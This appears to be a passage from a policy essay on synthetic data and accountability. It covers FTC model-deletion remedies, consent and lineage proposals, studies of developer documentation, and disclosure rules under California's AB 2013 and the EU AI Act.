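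Differential privacy is another option because it limits how much any one photograph can affect the generator. Hutson and colleagues point out that it masks a record's influence without removing it, so it would not satisfy a strict erasure order. A regulator looking for a proportionate remedy might still decide that such a small influence did not justify rebuilding eleven models.

### Who bears the cost of deletion

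The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate. According to Hutson and colleagues, Wilf-Townsend would weigh how culpable the company was, how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, and whether a less drastic remedy would work.

Synthetic data makes it harder to judge how much a piece of original data contributed to a model. In the ten-shard example, one photograph could put eleven models at risk of deletion even if its effect on each was too small to measure. As worded, the Cambridge Analytica order sets no minimum contribution. Its wording is broad enough to cover synthetic data, but that breadth also strengthens Wilf-Townsend's objection.

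The objection is much weaker if a company trained its generator entirely on unlawfully obtained photographs. Every synthetic face would then depend on the violation, and so would a recognition model trained only on those faces. Letting the company keep that model would reward it for training on the generator's output instead of on the photographs themselves.

Christina Lee, another legal scholar, raises a different problem in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. AI systems often pass through a supply chain of several companies, and Lee argues that deletion can burden innocent companies in the chain more than blameworthy ones.

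A recent case partly fits that description. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without the users' knowledge and in breach of its own privacy policy. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026 without a financial penalty. In April Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. By then it had had years to benefit from the photos.

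Clarifai knew which photos to delete, but a developer that bought synthetic faces made from them might not know that its data came from a dating site. An order like the one against Cambridge Analytica would not help much, because it binds only the company and people who have received notice of the order and act on the company's behalf or in concert with it. It would not normally bind a developer that had bought synthetic faces in good faith.

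### The FTC's approach in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has recently seemed less willing to order model deletion. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Meador added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* took the remarks as a sign that deletion could fall out of use.

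The OkCupid order bars the companies from misleading users. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the companies must create specified records for ten years and keep each for five. The FTC can inspect documents and take depositions. These measures should make it easier to check whether OkCupid keeps its privacy promises, but they would not necessarily show what another company had built from OkCupid users' photos.

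The FTC has also become more concerned about burdening AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC decided that its complaint had not described a violation of the law and that keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr order did not involve model deletion, so the decision is only indirect evidence. But the same concern could make the FTC reluctant to order a company to delete a long chain of models, especially if it could not show clearly how each one derived from unlawfully obtained data.

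In 2024, Whitney and Norman could point to several recent deletion cases and argue that the threat of losing a model had changed companies' incentives. If the FTC now seldom orders deletion, that threat is weaker, and a company has less reason to use synthetic data to hide where its model came from.

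## Proposed remedies and the rules now in force

A deletion order comes after a company has built its model. The remedies that Whitney and Norman propose would apply earlier, when a developer chooses its data and records where the data came from. They suggest four:

- making synthetic data only from properly consented or responsibly designed sources
- collecting less data and recording its lineage
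- writing documentation standards suited to synthetic data
- letting communities make synthetic data about themselves

They do not develop any of these far enough for a regulator to adopt. The community proposal gets about two paragraphs, and lineage gets a few sentences. They leave two large questions to future research: how to produce less risky synthetic data and how governance should deal with consent.

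### Consented seed data

The first proposal builds on a 2022 argument by Hannah Brown and colleagues that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly agreed to make public. Brown and colleagues reasoned that developers can rarely tell which online text people meant for everyone and which they meant for a particular audience. Whitney and Norman think this argument also supports synthetic data, provided that developers generate it from properly consented data or design it responsibly, though they do not define "responsibly".

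Getting consent for the seed data would remove the original wrong. If a company accurately tells people what it will do with their face scans and they agree, it hasn't deceived them, so using the scans to generate synthetic data doesn't conceal a breach.

Whitney and Norman accept that consent is difficult, if not impossible, to carry across several degrees of separation from the people who gave it. Suppose that 511 people let a designer scan their heads, but half of them agree only to their scans being used in video games. If the designer blends all the scans into one statistical model, respecting everyone's terms means using the resulting faces only in games. Then suppose the designer sells the faces to a company that trains its own generator on them and sells the output to a third company, which has seen neither the scans nor the consent forms. If one participant withdraws, all three companies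 may have to rebuild something, including the two that have never heard of that person.

### Minimisation and lineage records

Whitney and Norman call data minimisation and lineage a first step, citing a 2022 paper on model deletion by Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters. Lineage records address the strongest part of the consent argument, which concerns tracing and proof. With a good record, an investigator could trace a synthetic face back to the generator and the photographs it was trained on, then check what the people in them had agreed to. The record would also help anyone who asks a company to erase their data under the EU's "right to be forgotten", a right that Whitney and Norman say synthetic data complicates.

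Minimisation and lineage can conflict. A developer that deletes its seed photographs once the generator works minimises its data but destroys the best evidence of whose faces it used. A full list of the people in the photographs would preserve that evidence, but the list is personal data too. As a compromise, which Whitney and Norman do not discuss, the developer could keep each dataset's source, date and consent terms, along with a digital fingerprint of each file. An investigator could then check whether a particular photograph had been in the collection, although an ordinary file fingerprint would not match a cropped copy.

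Companies also write their own records, and a dishonest company can leave out a scraped dataset. Outsiders have a better chance of noticing the omission when one company sells data to another, because the sale leaves contracts and invoices. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, note that supply-chain governance of data breaks down when the same people generate, process and train on the data. An investigator then has little to rely on except internal logs and technical tests such as membership inference.

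### Participatory synthetic data

Whitney and Norman's most distinctive idea is "participatory synthetic data", which the groups it represents would make for their own purposes. They are encouraged by Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. They cite work by Stephanie Carroll Rainie, Tahu Kukutai and colleagues (2019) as evidence that Indigenous communities have pushed back effectively against categories imposed by outsiders. The idea suits the problem of diversity-washing well, because a community could decide which faces, hairstyles and clothing represent it instead of accepting whatever a software company offers under a racial label.

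They also use a five-level framework for participatory data stewardship from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. An organisation can inform people about how it uses their data, consult them, involve them in governance through panels, design the governance with them, or let them make decisions through citizen-led boards. Whitney and Norman point out that even the lowest level requires that people can see what happens to their data, which synthetic data can prevent. Their own proposal seems to need one of the top two levels.

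They do not say who would run the generator, pay for it or own the output, and they give no example of a community that has made its own synthetic data. Their closest examples are communities that helped annotate datasets for under-served languages and a Detroit organisation that vets research partnerships to prevent exploitation.

Participation would not settle the consent question either. A community board could approve a face generator even if a member whose photographs are in the seed data objected, but under a law like Illinois's, the board's approval could not replace that member's written consent. Indigenous nations often have institutions with the authority to decide collectively, but there is no such institution for "Middle Eastern people", one of the groups that the Synthesis AI software represented badly.

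Many model subjects will also be outside the community. A store that buys a recognition system trained on one group's synthetic faces will use it on everyone who comes in. Even if the system recognises members of the group more accurately, they may not benefit, since Whitney and Norman themselves warn that making disadvantaged communities highly visible often hurts them. Controlling what the data is used for therefore matters at least as much as controlling how it is made.

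Whitney and Norman think large companies might have a business reason to take part. As more generated text appears online, companies find it harder to distinguish from human writing, so data with a known origin should become more valuable. But they cite a study by Lara Groves and colleagues, who found that the profit motive and worries about exploitation were significant barriers to public participation in commercial AI labs.

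### What developers record

Whitney and Norman hoped that future research would examine why developers use synthetic data and the routines around its use. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) have since done some of that work. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, they interviewed 19 AI practitioners and 10 responsible-AI experts from 14 US organisations between May and August 2024.

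The practitioners rarely prioritized documentation. Some thought their code or prompts were enough, and one described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better, which did not fit the team's fast pace. Kapania and colleagues do not count how many participants kept provenance records. Their sample was small, and most of the practitioners worked with text, so the interviews provide little evidence about face data.

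The interviews contain the closest thing to direct evidence that developers use synthetic data to get around consent. One practitioner said that generating data avoided the "lengthier processes" of securing data rights. Another said the team had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days and handle people's requests about it under the GDPR, while the synthetic version did not have "those same encumbrances". Neither admitted to breaking the law, and practitioners called the approach a grey area. Still, these developers valued synthetic data partly because it freed them from duties to data subjects, as Whitney and Norman had predicted without giving an example.

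In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues analysed 52 papers on synthetic text generation, drawn from five leading conferences. Of these, 47 reused existing datasets, and 32 of the 47 drew on material from social media, online platforms or news outlets. In 46 papers, the researchers used a language model to generate the data. None of the 52 gave evidence of substantive documentation of how the data was generated.

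Alvarado Garcia and colleagues selected only papers with a section explaining how the data was generated, so all the papers behind that last result described their methods to some extent. They seem to have lacked a fuller record of sources and assumptions that somebody reusing the data could rely on.

One of the 52 papers shows why such a record matters. It describes an effort to produce synthetic therapy transcripts in Spanish from 30 hours of counselling videos publicly available on YouTube. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues question whether the videos were authentic. If they were, the patients had a strong interest in what happened to the recordings, yet someone who received only the synthetic transcripts could not tell that those patients were the source.

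Both studies cite Whitney and Norman, but neither tests their argument about the FTC. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list getting around consent among the known risks and recommend tools for recording the seed data and the choice of generator. Kapania and colleagues cite the paper for a different point, that treating synthetic data as a cure-all can silence public participation. They suggest that regulation could require developers to document their prompts, settings and changes to the output. These records would help an investigator reconstruct how a company made its data, but might not show whose data it used. The language model was trained on many people's writing before anyone typed a prompt, and the developer using it may know very little about those people.

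### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, already requires developers to post a summary of their training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The law took effect for developers on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Its definition of synthetic data generation, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, refers to "seed data" used to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics.

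The duty to disclose is much weaker than that definition might suggest. The text as amended in 2025, listed in AGORA as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires a developer to state whether it used synthetic data generation. Explaining why is optional, and that item does not require the developer to identify the seed data.

Other items might reveal more, since developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether the datasets include personal information. If a developer trained its own generator on CASIA-WebFace, a regulator could argue that CASIA-WebFace was among the datasets used in development. If the developer bought the generated faces instead, it could name the seller as the source, report that it had used synthetic data and perhaps say that the data contained no personal information, without having to mention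 CASIA-WebFace.

For augmented data, the law requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified a dataset and for what purpose. An earlier version of the bill went further and would have required developers to describe the modifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)*.

The summaries published so far are broad. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and synthetic data. This lists synthetic data as a separate source, even though it may derive from the others.

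AB 2013 might help the FTC in a way that Whitney and Norman did not consider. Deception claims over scraped photographs are hard to bring, but the California law requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their data, and a false summary could itself be deceptive. The FTC would still have to show that the falsehood mattered to consumers. California has defended the law by arguing that the summaries help people compare AI systems, and that argument would support the FTC's claim.

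That defence is now before the courts. Elon Musk's xAI argues that the law compels speech and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026. The judge found that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force but sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

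### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. In its section on synthetic data, providers state whether they used AI-generated data and identify the models that generated it.

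This goes further than California's rule, because an investigator who knows the name of a generator can look into it next. If the generator is a general-purpose model on the EU market, its provider must publish a summary too. But a specialised face generator would not normally count as general-purpose, so the investigator may find no summary for it.

Neither disclosure rule covers systems that only recognise faces, the technology at the centre of Whitney and Norman's paper, because they are not generative AI under the California law or general-purpose models under the European one. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do cover many uses of face recognition. Article 10(2) requires data governance to cover the origin of data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Providers must also describe the provenance of their training data in technical documentation, which they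 prepare for regulators rather than the public.

| Rule | Systems covered | What the developer must disclose or record | Does it reveal the seed data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians | Whether it used synthetic data generation | Only if the seed dataset is listed as a source |
| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models | Whether it used synthetic data, and which models made it | Indirectly, through the generator |
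| AI Act, Article 10(2) and technical documentation | High-risk systems | Origin and provenance of training data | Possibly, to regulators |
| AI Act, Article 10(5) | High-risk systems, when correcting bias with sensitive data | Why other data, including synthetic data, would not do | No |

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to encouraging the practice that worries Whitney and Norman, replacing real data with synthetic data. It lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. A provider that uses the sensitive data must record why other data would not work. The article does not require a provider that uses synthetic data to explain where the data came from or how well it represents the group concerned. It is therefore easier for a provider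 to fill gaps in a face dataset with generated images, which is how diversity-washing starts.

The word "effectively" in Article 10(5) limits the problem, because a provider could cite results like ArcFace's inflated score in Norman's synthetic line-ups as evidence that a synthetic test would miss real errors. The article also does not excuse seed data that breaches the GDPR.

The Act as adopted would have applied most of these high-risk rules from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. It also proposed extending the permission in Article 10(5) to other AI systems and models, so that more developers could use sensitive data to correct bias. They would still have to consider synthetic data first.

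Some researchers would welcome more of this substitution. Thakur and Hausenloy see synthetic data as a tool for governing advanced AI and recommend generating extra examples where real data is sparse. They want developers to test these examples against real data and document how they generated them, which would guard against some diversity-washing. They do not discuss whether the people the original data came from should have a say.
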